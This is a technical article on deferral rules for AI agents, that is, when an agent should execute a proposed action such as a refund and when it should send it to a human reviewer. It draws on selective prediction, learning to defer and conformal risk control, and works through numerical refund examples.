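# When an AI agent should act and when it should defer: selective prediction and learning to defer applied to actions

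## What it means for an agent to defer an action

An agent defers an action when it leaves the decision to a person instead of acting. For example, an agent that handles refunds for a shop might settle most claims itself and pass the doubtful ones to a member of staff, who approves or refuses them. Whoever sets up the agent has to choose which claims it defers. Deferring none would let every mistake take effect, but deferring all of them would save staff no work, and the AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that people who review every action end up rubber-stamping them.

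Since 1970, researchers have studied classifiers (programs that assign a case to one of a fixed set of categories) that can decline to answer when an error is likely. Later work let the classifier pass the case to an expert. The resulting theory specifies exactly when to decline. Much of it applies to actions such as refunds or file deletions, but some does not, because an action changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice.

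### Agents, proposed actions and trajectories

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". It describes an agent as having a language model that chooses the next step, a set of tools (outside functions the model can call) and written instructions. A simple chatbot doesn't meet the definition because its model does not control how a task is carried out. Some tools only fetch information, for example by querying a database or reading a document. Deferral matters most for tools that change something, for example by sending an email or updating a customer's record.

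Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, give a formal version. At turn $i$ the agent draws an action $A_i$ that depends on the current state of the environment and on the last thing the agent observed. The action changes the state, and a new observation comes back, such as a tool's output or a reply from the user:

$$A_i \sim P_{\pi,\mathcal{T}}(\cdot \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}), \qquad E_i = h(E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}, A_i), \qquad O_i \sim P(\cdot \mid A_i, E_i)$$

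Here $\pi$ is the language model, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of tools, $E$ the state, $O$ the observation and $h$ a fixed rule for updating the state. The state consists of the log of the conversation and tool calls so far, which the agent can read in full, and the underlying database, which the agent sees only through its tools. A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one task. Ordinary question answering is the special case with one turn, in which the only possible action is to answer. In longer tasks, an action can affect later turns. For example, after a wrong refund at turn four, the agent works at turn five from a database in which the money has already gone.

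In these equations an action takes effect as soon as the agent draws it. Deferral adds a step between choosing an action and carrying it out. A proposed action is one that the agent has chosen, with its details filled in (which customer, which order, how much), but has not yet carried out. A deferral rule decides whether the agent executes each proposed action or passes it to a reviewer, the person who approves or blocks it. OpenAI's developer documentation describes the same arrangement for its agent software. The model can still decide that it needs to cancel an order, for example, but the run then pauses until a person approves or rejects the call.

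A deferral rule can take more into account if it is applied after the agent has proposed an action. A rule applied earlier can be based only on the request, for instance by treating all refund claims as risky. A rule applied to the proposal can also take into account the amount of the refund and the account it would go to. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory around rules applied after the proposal. The agent first produces the output it would give without help, and a strategy then uses both the situation and that output to decide whether to keep the output or seek support. The paper also allows variants that save computation by skipping the first output or generating only part of it.

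*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple deferral rule in which the agent escalates an action if its estimated probability of success is too low, if it is on a list of irreversible actions, or if it costs more than the agent may spend alone. Only the first condition uses an estimate of error. The other two send an action to a person however reliable the agent is on that kind of case. OpenAI's guide likewise recommends human oversight for large refunds until confidence in the agent has grown.

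At the other extreme, *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty alone to decide when to defer. A small language model proposes each action, and a formula turns the model's output probabilities into an uncertainty score. If the score is above a threshold, the decision goes to a larger and more expensive model, whose choice the system always executes. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, deferring about 15% of decisions was enough to match the larger model working alone. A human reviewer could replace the larger model without changing the mechanism, but each deferral would then take minutes or hours, and the reviewer would get tired.

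### Selective prediction and learning to defer

Selective prediction, also known as classification with a reject option, is one of two research traditions that bear on the choice of a deferral rule. It lets a model decline when it is unsure. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) traces the field to 1970 papers by Chow and by Hellman. Roughly, Chow's rule is to decline when the probability of error exceeds the penalty for declining. The rule accounts for what happens to the case afterwards only through that penalty.

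In learning to defer, the choice between acting and deferring depends on who would handle the case better. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), which credits the idea to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, describes a policy that either uses its own prediction or delegates to an expert, who may be a human or another model. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag define the system's loss by the classifier's error when it predicts and by the expert's error when it defers. A classifier that is right 60% of the time on some kind of case should therefore decide those cases itself if the expert is right 55% of the time, while one that is right 90% of the time should defer to an expert who is right 97% of the time if asking adds little to the loss.

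A person may beat a very good model by having information the model lacks, according to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026). A doctor who has treated a patient for years knows things that no database records, and a content moderator can draw on cultural context when a post is ambiguous. A shop's employee might remember that a courier lost a van of parcels on Tuesday.

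Selective prediction and learning to defer can give opposite advice about the same refund. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer with the same records would be wrong just as often. Under selective prediction with a modest penalty for declining, the agent hands the case over, whereas under learning to defer it keeps the case, because a review would take time and improve nothing. Kiyani and colleagues apply this comparison to agents by treating uncertainty as a joint property of the agent and its source of support. They aim to control missed support, which occurs when the agent acts alone in a case where help would have materially improved the result.

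### Assumptions behind the theory

Selective prediction and learning to defer were both developed for single predictions, such as a label for one image. Their standard results rely on some or all of five assumptions, each of which is harder to justify for actions.

1. The system makes one decision at a time, and no decision affects the next. A classifier that mislabels one photograph sees the same second photograph as it would have seen anyway. Piatrashyn and colleagues give the contrasting case from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, where one step onto a lava tile can ruin the whole episode.

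2. Cases are exchangeable: the cases used to set the rule and the cases that come later could swap places in the order without changing their joint distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues make the stronger and more common assumption that all cases are independent draws from one distribution. Piatrashyn and colleagues ran into the difficulty directly. They set their threshold on episodes that the small model played alone, and calling the larger model then altered the uncertainty scores at later steps, so that the number of deferrals drifted a little from the planned one. They report that the effect was not severe.

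3. Every case has a right answer that someone can check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) relaxes a good deal, since it lets cases arrive in any order and lets the experts and their costs change over time, yet it still scores the system and the experts against one fixed ground truth. Agents often lack that. ALFWorld supplies no correct action for the intermediate steps of a task, so Piatrashyn and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.2, label 2,411 steps. It marked 856 as wrong, and those labels are only as good as its judgement.

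4. Declining has a fixed cost. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes selective prediction as rejection at a specified cost, and Mozannar and Sontag allow an added fee for asking the expert that depends on the case. The price of stopping an agent depends on more than the case: on how many other requests are waiting, and on how much of the task cannot proceed without an answer.

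5. A person is always available and usually right. Learning to defer does allow for experts who make mistakes, but *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) lists among the usual constraints of this literature that the experts' predictions exist in advance and that their behaviour stays fixed. Live reviewers go home at night. AWS advises its customers to plan for the case in which the primary reviewer cannot be reached, and its warning about rubber stamps implies that a reviewer's accuracy depends on how much the rule sends.

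### A refund in numbers

The calculations use a single example. A customer asks an online shop for a refund, and a customer-service agent looks into the claim and proposes an amount. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which tests automatic graders on a simulated retailer of this kind, lists what the agent must get right: the customer's identity, the order, the policy for that item, the customer's eligibility, and the exact amount. The refund is wrong if the agent gets any of these wrong.

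An agent's error may not be obvious. In a case from *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), a customer returning items from two orders asks the shop to refund each order to the other's payment method. The customer and the items are genuine, but policy requires each refund to go to the original payment method, so an agent that grants the request issues the refunds incorrectly.

The costs below are in arbitrary units, invented for illustration.

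| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ | loss if the agent executes a wrong refund (the stakes) | 200 |
| $B$ | loss if a right refund is blocked | 20 |
| $c$ | cost of the reviewer's time for one review | 4 |
| $d$ | cost of the delay while the review is pending | 1 |
| $q$ | estimated probability that the proposed refund is wrong | varies by case |

Executing a correct refund costs nothing, and executing a wrong one costs 200. Every deferral costs $c + d = 5$, whatever the reviewer decides. If the reviewer then refuses a correct refund, the total rises to 25 because the customer has been turned away unfairly. If the reviewer approves a wrong refund, the shop also loses the 200, for a total of 205.

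If ten of a hundred proposed refunds are wrong, executing them all costs 2,000, while sending them all to a reviewer who never errs costs 500. If only one is wrong, executing them all costs 200 and reviewing them all still costs 500. The better policy depends on the error rate, and a rule that uses each refund's $q$ can do better than either blanket policy. The point at which to switch from executing to reviewing also depends on how often the reviewer is mistaken.

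### What the probability $q$ refers to

Here $q$ is the probability that this particular action is wrong. It is easy to confuse with the model's confidence in its wording. A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability that the model would write those exact words.

A model can give a low probability to each wording of an answer it consistently reaches, or a high probability to an answer that changes when it is sampled again. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) gives the example of "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris", which state the same fact but can have different probabilities. Similarly, a model may spread its probability over many phrasings of the same correct refund message, so that each phrasing has a low probability. In *Do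 small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with near-total certainty at the token level, but five repeated samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The correct answer was B.

Tool calls show the same weakness. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the probability a model gave to the tool name it wrote could identify wrong calls. On one of the four models, Gemma 3 4B, it did no better than chance. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so the comparison is rough. Even a reliable signal about the tool's name would not show whether the refund is for the right amount.

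Output probabilities can help separate right actions from wrong ones. When Piatrashyn and colleagues scored the text of the proposed action, their best measure separated right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same measure applied to the model's written reasoning reached only 0.60. But a score that ranks actions is not necessarily a probability, and the rule in the refund example needs a probability to multiply by $L$. If the agent reports $q = 0.1$ for refunds that turn out wrong four times in ten, the rule gives an expected loss of 20 for executing one, when the true expected loss is 80.

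Such an agent is not calibrated. If it were, one in ten of the cases to which it assigned a 0.1 probability of error would be wrong. Calibration is necessary for deciding which actions to defer, but not sufficient. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a predictor can satisfy the weakest form of calibration by giving every case the overall average. If a tenth of all refunds are wrong, an agent that reports 0.1 every time is calibrated in that sense, but its reports are useless for choosing which refunds to defer.

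The chance that an action is wrong is also easy to confuse with the chance that the task fails. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured estimates of task success on 100 software-repair tasks. After a coding agent wrote a patch, a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of the patches were correct. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 were also far too optimistic. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact gaps may not hold. The more durable finding is that rescaling the estimates can correct their average error but not their order. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction reduced the average calibration error to 0.01, but the estimates still distinguished correct patches from incorrect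 ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.58).

Even an accurate estimate of task success would not give $q$, because an agent can issue a correct refund and then fail the task by sending the customer the wrong return address. Oh and colleagues observe that high uncertainty at a step may mean only that several actions would be valid, rather than that the agent is wrong, as when a shop's policy permits either store credit or a refund to the card. When they tested three common uncertainty measures on the customer-service tasks of *τ²-Bench* (2025), with two models as the agent, the AUROC for predicting whether the whole task would succeed ranged from 0.47 to 0.69.

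## The reject option and Chow's rule

The reject option began with machines that read printed characters. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters hard to tell apart. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated the choice between naming a character and rejecting it as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow gave a weight to each outcome (error, rejection or correct reading) and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. In 1970 he worked out how errors and rejections trade off in such a system, and the resulting rule is called Chow's rule.

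### Deriving the rule

Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs $r$. For a case $x$, let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the true label is $y$. A classifier that answers $\hat y$ has an expected loss equal to its chance of being wrong, $1 - p(\hat y \mid x)$. The most probable label makes this as small as possible, so the best available answer has an expected loss of

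$$q(x) = 1 - \max_y p(y \mid x).$$

Rejecting costs $r$ whatever the truth is. Since no decision affects any other case, the average loss is lowest when every case gets the cheaper of the two options:

$$\text{reject if } q(x) > r, \qquad \text{answer if } q(x) < r.$$

When $q(x) = r$, predicting and rejecting have the same expected loss. With only two labels, $q(x)$ never exceeds one half, because the more probable label is correct at least half the time. Rejection can therefore reduce the expected loss only if $r$ is below one half.

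When some errors cost more than others, the rule keeps its form. The conditional risk, which is the expected loss of the best answer to that case, takes the place of $q(x)$:

$$\rho(x) = \min_{\hat y} \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \ell(y, \hat y),$$

where $\ell(y, \hat y)$ is the loss from answering $\hat y$ when the truth is $y$.

In the refund example, we assume for now that the reviewer never errs. Executing the refund has an expected loss of $200q$, and deferring it costs $c + d = 5$. The agent should defer when $200q > 5$, so when $q$ exceeds 2.5%. A refund with a 1% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 2, so the agent executes it. At 10% the expected loss is 20, so the agent defers.

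Suppose the agent can also close customers' accounts, and that a wrong closure costs 2,000. If a review still costs 5, the threshold falls to 0.25%, or one error in 400. An error rate that low is hard to verify, because a shop would need about 1,200 closures without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was under 0.25%.

The agent might also be able to refuse a claim without asking anyone. Suppose that every wrong refund is one the shop should have refused outright. Refusing then has an expected loss of $20(1-q)$, since blocking a right refund costs 20, and this drops below 5 once $q$ passes 75%. So the agent executes when $q$ is below 2.5%, refuses when it is above 75% and defers in between. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, built classifiers of this kind by setting two thresholds on one score and abstaining between them. If a review costs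 the same whatever the truth is, his condition for abstaining is that the review costs no more than $LB/(L+B)$ in the notation of the refund example, or about 18 here. If a review costs more than that, the agent should decide every claim alone.

### Rejection without a stated cost

Chow's rule needs a rejection cost in the same units as the loss from an error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, point out that the two may have different units. A shop can measure a wrong refund in money, but it would have to guess a monetary value for a customer's irritation at waiting. The guess matters because, in Pietraszek's simulations, the number of rejected cases depended heavily on the stated rejection cost. He therefore proposed two models that replace the cost with a limit.

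Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the system acts on case $x$. Coverage, the share of cases on which it acts, is $\phi = \mathbb{E}[a(x)]$. Selective risk, the average loss on those cases, is $R = \mathbb{E}[\rho(x)\,a(x)]/\phi$.

- The bounded-abstention model minimises $R$ while keeping $\phi$ at or above a required coverage.
- The bounded-improvement model maximises $\phi$ while keeping $R$ at or below a permitted risk.

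Bounded abstention suits a system with a fixed number of staff to review rejected cases. Pietraszek caps the share of cases the system may reject at the expert's working speed divided by the rate at which cases arrive. If 400 refunds come in each day and staff can review 60, the agent may defer at most 15%. Chow had already considered a version of this in 1957, minimising the error rate at a given rejection rate. Bounded improvement suits tasks where the acceptable error is fixed in advance. Pietraszek's example is a medical test that must reduce the cost of errors to a chosen level while leaving as few patients as possible undecided.

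According to *Constrained Binary Decision Making*, the optimal strategies for both models were found only in later work. Franc and colleagues proved that these strategies have the same form as Chow's rule: the system acts when the conditional risk is below a threshold and rejects when it is above. For cases exactly on the threshold, it may have to act on a random fraction of them.

To see why, suppose an agent executes a refund with a 10% chance of being wrong and defers one with a 4% chance. If it swaps them, coverage stays the same and the expected number of errors falls. Such a swap is possible unless the rule executes everything below some level of risk and nothing above it. The same reasoning applies when the permitted risk is fixed, because executing refunds in order of increasing risk gives the most coverage before the average reaches the limit.

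The three models can still place the threshold very differently. Take a hundred invented refunds:

| Number of refunds | Chance that each is wrong | Expected number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.40 |
| 15 | 4% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 20% | 2.00 |
| 5 | 60% | 3.00 |

With a review cost of 5, Chow's rule executes the 70 safest refunds and defers 30. If staff can review only 15, the agent executes 85, and about 1.5% of those are wrong. If instead the shop allows up to 2% of executed refunds to be wrong, the agent executes the same 85 plus a quarter of the ten refunds in the 20% group. On average, that gives 1.75 errors in 87.5 refunds, or exactly 2%.

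So a 2% limit lets through refunds that have a 20% chance of being wrong, because the limit applies to the average and the many safe refunds offset a few risky ones. Executing one of these risky refunds has an expected loss of 40, while reviewing it would cost 5. A shop that sets this limit is acting as though a review cost 40, probably without meaning to.

The bounded models have a practical advantage because they need only the order of the cases. Franc and colleagues call a score proper if it ranks cases in the same order as their conditional risk, and the threshold on such a score can be set from labelled data. An agent whose estimates are all a quarter of the true values could still rank its refunds perfectly. Plotting selective risk at each level of coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, a common way to compare scores.

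### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

A classifier may be likely to err because the evidence fits more than one label, or because it was trained on too few similar cases. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls declining for the first reason ambiguity rejection and declining for the second novelty rejection.

Suppose a customer says that a parcel never arrived, but the courier's log shows it was left on the doorstep. If 40% of such claims turn out to be false, nobody working from the same records can get their error rate much below 40%, even after seeing many similar claims. This case is ambiguous. A refund on an order paid for with a voucher that the shop introduced yesterday is unfamiliar rather than ambiguous. The shop's policy may settle it completely, but the agent has no earlier cases to go on.

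Chow's rule deals only with ambiguity. Chow assumed that the character style and the noise statistics were known, and no case is unfamiliar to a system that has the true probabilities. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) classes Chow's approach and both bounded models as ambiguity rejection, and treats novelty rejection, which covers cases that look unlike the training data, as a separate framework.

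Recent work measures how much of the risk comes from a lack of data. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025), the predictor abstains when its regret exceeds the rejection cost. Regret is the expected extra loss compared with a predictor that has the true model:

$$E(x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, y}\big[\ell(H(x,D), y) - \ell(h(x,\theta), y)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $H$ is the predictor learned from it, $\theta$ is the parameters of the true model, and $h$ is the best predictor when $\theta$ is known. The expectation is over the possible values of $\theta$ given $D$. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) also splits total risk into regret and a part that no amount of data would remove.

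Chow's rule and the regret rule can lead to different decisions. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of error on both the missing parcel and the voucher. With the true model, the chance of error would be 28% on the parcel and 5% on the voucher, so the regret is 2% on the parcel and 25% on the voucher. At a rejection cost of 2.5%, the agent defers both cases under Chow's rule but only the voucher under the regret rule.

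Which is better depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer can find out the truth, perhaps by phoning the courier, deferring removes the whole 30% and Chow's rule is right. A reviewer who knows the shop's policy thoroughly but sees only the agent's records can remove no more than the regret, and deferring the parcel would waste their time.

### When the estimate is wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only if $q$ is the true probability of error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

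Suppose the agent reports a 1% chance of error on each of a hundred refunds for foreign orders, but the true chance is 4%. Under Chow's rule, the agent executes them all. It estimates an expected loss of 200, but the true expected loss is 800, and reviewing all the refunds would have cost 500. Lowering the threshold for foreign orders to 0.625% would correct for the fourfold underestimate, but the shop would have to discover the underestimate first.

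Chow showed in 1970 that an operator can calculate a system's error rate from how its rejection rate changes with the threshold, without checking any answers. The calculation relies on the system's probability estimates, so if they are wrong, the calculated error rate is wrong too, and the estimates alone will not reveal the problem.

A common rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* also uses, rejects a case when the largest class probability is too low. But a classifier has to divide a total probability of one among its labels, and it may give nearly all of it to one label even when the case is unlike anything in its training data. The rule then accepts the kind of case on which the probability estimate is least trustworthy.

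Language models have a similar problem judging what they can do. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, asked models to decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. The models tended to overestimate their ability, and prompting alone did not fix this.

Training helped, but matching the right overall rate of delegation was a poor guide to success. After training on examples with written reasons from a stronger model, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics questions itself, close to the 81.8% it was able to solve. But it chose correctly whether to delegate on only 79.0% of the questions, so it would have done slightly better by never delegating. Reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct choice raised that figure to 87.8%. These were small models, with at most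 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may judge themselves better, but an agent of any size can defer the right number of actions and still defer the wrong ones.

### A separate predictor and rejector

Chow's rule uses one set of probabilities both to choose the answer and to decide whether to give it. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, split the job between two functions: a predictor $h$, which chooses a label, and a rejector, written $g$ here, which accepts a case when $g(x) > 0$. The system learns both from labelled examples by trying to minimise

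$$\mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[g(x) > 0] + r\,\mathbf{1}[g(x) \leq 0].$$

The first term adds 1 for an error on an accepted case, and the second adds $r$ for a rejection. Minimising this loss directly is computationally hard, so the paper instead minimises smoother functions that bound it from above.

If the true probabilities were available, the separate rejector would add nothing, because the best rejector would be a threshold on the predictor's confidence. It becomes useful when the predictor is too simple for its task. Cortes and colleagues give the example of a predictor that divides a line at one point. Its confidence grows with distance from that point, so a confidence threshold can reject only a band around it, but the cases that need rejecting lie at one far end of the line.

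A shop could run into the same problem with a refund predictor that uses only the time since purchase. It approves claims made within thirty days and is most confident about the newest purchases. But many claims made within an hour of purchase come from people using stolen cards. A confidence rule would send staff the claims from around day thirty and approve the fraudulent first-hour claims. A separate rejector could learn to send staff the first-hour claims.

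In experiments by Cortes and colleagues, their algorithm did notably better than the best existing method based on confidence. But adding a rejector to a finished model won't necessarily give the same gain. Yang and colleagues tried small add-on assessors that left the solving model unchanged, and these scored between 0.62 and 0.73 on mathematics, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Training the solving model itself to assess its ability gave scores of 0.84 to 0.85.

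### Declining an action

Pietraszek explicitly leaves open how someone else classifies a rejected case. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, object that a constant rejection cost doesn't account for how good the expert is. Declining to label a photograph leaves the photograph unchanged, but things can change while an action is deferred, and a constant cost doesn't account for that either.

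Doing nothing can be harmful. If a bank's agent suspects that a thief is using a customer's card and defers the decision to freeze it, the thief can keep spending until someone answers. The bank has to choose what happens during the wait. A temporary freeze might embarrass an honest customer at a till, and leaving the card active might let a thief empty the account.

The cost of deferring also depends on how far the agent has got. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a coat for a larger size that costs less. The agent cancels the original order, reserves the last coat in the larger size, and must then refund the price difference. If it stops to ask about the refund, the customer has no order, and the reservation may lapse before anyone replies. Say this raises the delay cost $d$ from 1 to 30. Deferring then costs 34, and the threshold rises from 2.5% to 17%. If the refund has a 10% chance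 of being wrong, the agent would have deferred at the start of the task but now goes ahead.

Chow's derivation can accommodate a cost that varies from case to case, and Cortes and colleagues allow for one. But the derivation assumes that the case sets the cost, and here the agent increased it by cancelling the order first. The more the agent does without asking, the higher the cost of asking can become, and an agent following the rule then asks less. Had it asked about the refund before cancelling the first order, the cost of asking would have been 5.

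## Risk and coverage for a single action

If a shop has a score that ranks proposed actions from safest to riskiest, and a file of past proposals that staff have checked, it can count how many of those actions the agent would have taken at any threshold and how many of them would have been wrong.

Suppose the file holds 1,000 proposed actions, of which 60 are wrong. The shop sorts them by score, safest first, and tries three thresholds:

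| Actions executed | Wrong actions among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 900 | 27 | 90% | 3% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 100% | 6% | 6% |

As before, coverage is the share of actions that the agent executes, and selective risk is the average loss on them, here the share that are wrong. Joint risk is the share of all proposed actions that are both executed and wrong. If $\ell$ is the loss and $a$ is 1 when the agent executes and 0 when it defers, then

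$$\text{joint risk} = \mathbb{E}[\ell\,a] = \phi \times R,$$

where $\phi$ is coverage and $R$ is selective risk.

Errors are concentrated at the risky end of the file. The first 500 actions contain 5 wrong ones, the next 400 contain 22, and the last 100 contain 33. Raising coverage from 50% to 90% therefore adds 400 actions with a 5.5% error rate, more than twice the 2.5% threshold above which Chow's rule defers in the refund example.

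### Comparing scores

A threshold picks one point on the risk-coverage curve. To compare two scores over the whole curve, researchers often use the area under it:

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 R(\phi)\, d\phi.$$

A score that ranked the 1,000 actions at random would have a selective risk of about 6% at every coverage, so the area under its risk-coverage curve would be about 0.06. A perfect score would rank all 60 wrong actions last and have an area of about 0.002. If the wrong actions are spread evenly within each of the three groups, the shop's score has an area of about 0.018.

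This measure gives a lot of weight to errors at the safe end. If the action ranked safest of all is wrong, selective risk is 100% after one action, 50% after two, and so on. That one error adds about 0.0075 to the area, while an error ranked last adds about a millionth. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) therefore proposes the area under the joint-risk curve, to which the same top-ranked error adds only 0.001. This area depends on the share of actions the agent gets right ($\text{acc}$) and on the AUROC of the score:

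$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

In the example, accuracy is 94% and the AUROC is about 0.82, which gives an area of 0.012, compared with 0.03 for random ranking. An agent can reduce the area by making fewer mistakes or by ranking its mistakes better.

Comparing two systems at a single operating point each can be misleading when their coverage differs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%. But the second might do as well as the first if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about, so a fair comparison has to hold coverage fixed.

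A developer can make a language model abstain by training it to decide for itself, or by leaving it unchanged and putting a threshold on a separate confidence score. TruthRL, a training method that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstention as zero, beat a simple threshold at the same coverage. With token probabilities as the score, 59% of the answers that the threshold withheld would have been wrong. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, raised that to 85%, compared with 84% for TruthRL. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

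Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and added a threshold afterwards. Average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, although their method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Operators can also change its coverage by moving the threshold, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even after retraining with different rewards for abstaining. The tests used factual questions, so the margins may differ for tool calls. Adjustable coverage is probably useful for tool calls too, since a shop may want its agent to defer more in a week when fraud is common.

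### Putting a guarantee on a threshold

The table counts past actions. The next thousand may go worse, partly because the shop chose its threshold after looking at those counts.

An agent might want a threshold that never lets a wrong action through. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied when a learner can guarantee zero errors, assuming that an exact but unknown rule determines the labels. Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits the training data and answers only when all of those rules agree. If the true rule is among the candidates, the learner never errs. With a finite list of candidates, the share of cases it must reject shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With an infinite set, such as all straight-line boundaries between two classes, some distributions force any error-free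 learner to reject every case. Refund decisions are harder because the same records can fit both an honest claim and a false one.

So practical guarantees allow some risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses $m$ labelled cases to choose a threshold so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, selective risk is no higher than a chosen limit. The algorithm searches about $\log_2 m$ thresholds. At each one, it counts the errors among the accepted cases and computes the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few. Because any of these thresholds could look good by luck, it divides $\delta$ equally among them.

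For the 500 safest actions, the observed selective risk is 1%. If the shop had fixed that threshold in advance, it could be 95% confident that the true risk was below about 2.1%. If it chose the threshold by searching over ten candidates, the bound would rise to about 2.8%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was wrong about 6.5% of the time. They used about 5,000 labelled images to set a threshold that would, with 99.9% confidence, limit the error rate on answered images to 1%. On held-out images, the network answered 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong.

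### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simpler procedure with a different kind of guarantee. Suppose the shop has $n$ checked actions. Let $s_i$ be the risk score of action $i$, and let $\ell_i$ be 1 if the action was wrong and 0 if it was right. For a limit $\alpha$, the shop picks the highest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \le \tau] + 1\right) \le \alpha.$$

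The sum counts the wrong actions the agent would have executed at that threshold. The extra 1 counts the next action as if it were both wrong and executed.

Suppose the shop knew which of the $n+1$ actions, the $n$ old ones and the new one, were wrong. It could then pick the highest threshold at which executed wrong actions make up at most $\alpha$ of all $n+1$. If the actions are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of being both wrong and executed at that threshold is at most $\alpha$. The shop doesn't know whether the new action is wrong, so it counts that action as wrong and executed. That can only lower the threshold, and a lower threshold never makes the agent execute an action it would otherwise have deferred, so the joint risk stays at or below $\alpha$. The argument depends on exchangeability, which can fail once the rule itself changes which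 cases the agent meets.

The formula requires a minimum amount of data. Even if every checked action was right, the left side is $1/(n+1)$, which is at most 1% only when $n$ is 99 or more. With 98 cases and no errors, it is 1.01%, so the agent has to defer every action.

With the file of 1,000 actions and a 1% limit, the agent may execute up to 9 wrong actions, since $(9+1)/1{,}001$ is just under 1%. In the example, the tenth wrong action ranks about 590th, so the agent executes nearly 590 actions. The joint risk in the file is 0.9% and the selective risk is about 1.5%.

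The conformal guarantee needs only 99 cases, whereas a shop would need 299 executed actions without an error to be 95% confident that the selective risk was below 1%. Part of the difference is that the conformal guarantee is an average over all the files the shop might have collected. An unlucky file could give a threshold with a joint risk of 2%, and the guarantee would still hold because other files would give lower risks. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead limit the chance of choosing a threshold whose risk is too high.

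The procedure also works for losses measured in money if they have a maximum $B$, which replaces the extra 1. If a wrong refund costs at most 200 and the shop accepts an average loss of 2 per proposed action, the shop again needs 99 cases. For account closures, where a mistake costs 2,000, it needs 999 cases.

### Joint risk or selective risk

When coverage is low, a limit on joint risk only loosely constrains the error rate among executed actions. If an agent executes 20% of proposed actions and its joint risk is 1%, 5% of the actions it executes are wrong. At 2% coverage, half of them could be wrong under the same limit.

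*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) recommends controlling joint risk when total harm must stay under a fixed limit, and selective risk when only low-risk cases should go ahead. A shop that can tolerate ten wrong refunds for every thousand proposed should limit joint risk. If it tells customers that its automatic refunds are 99% accurate, that is a claim about selective risk.

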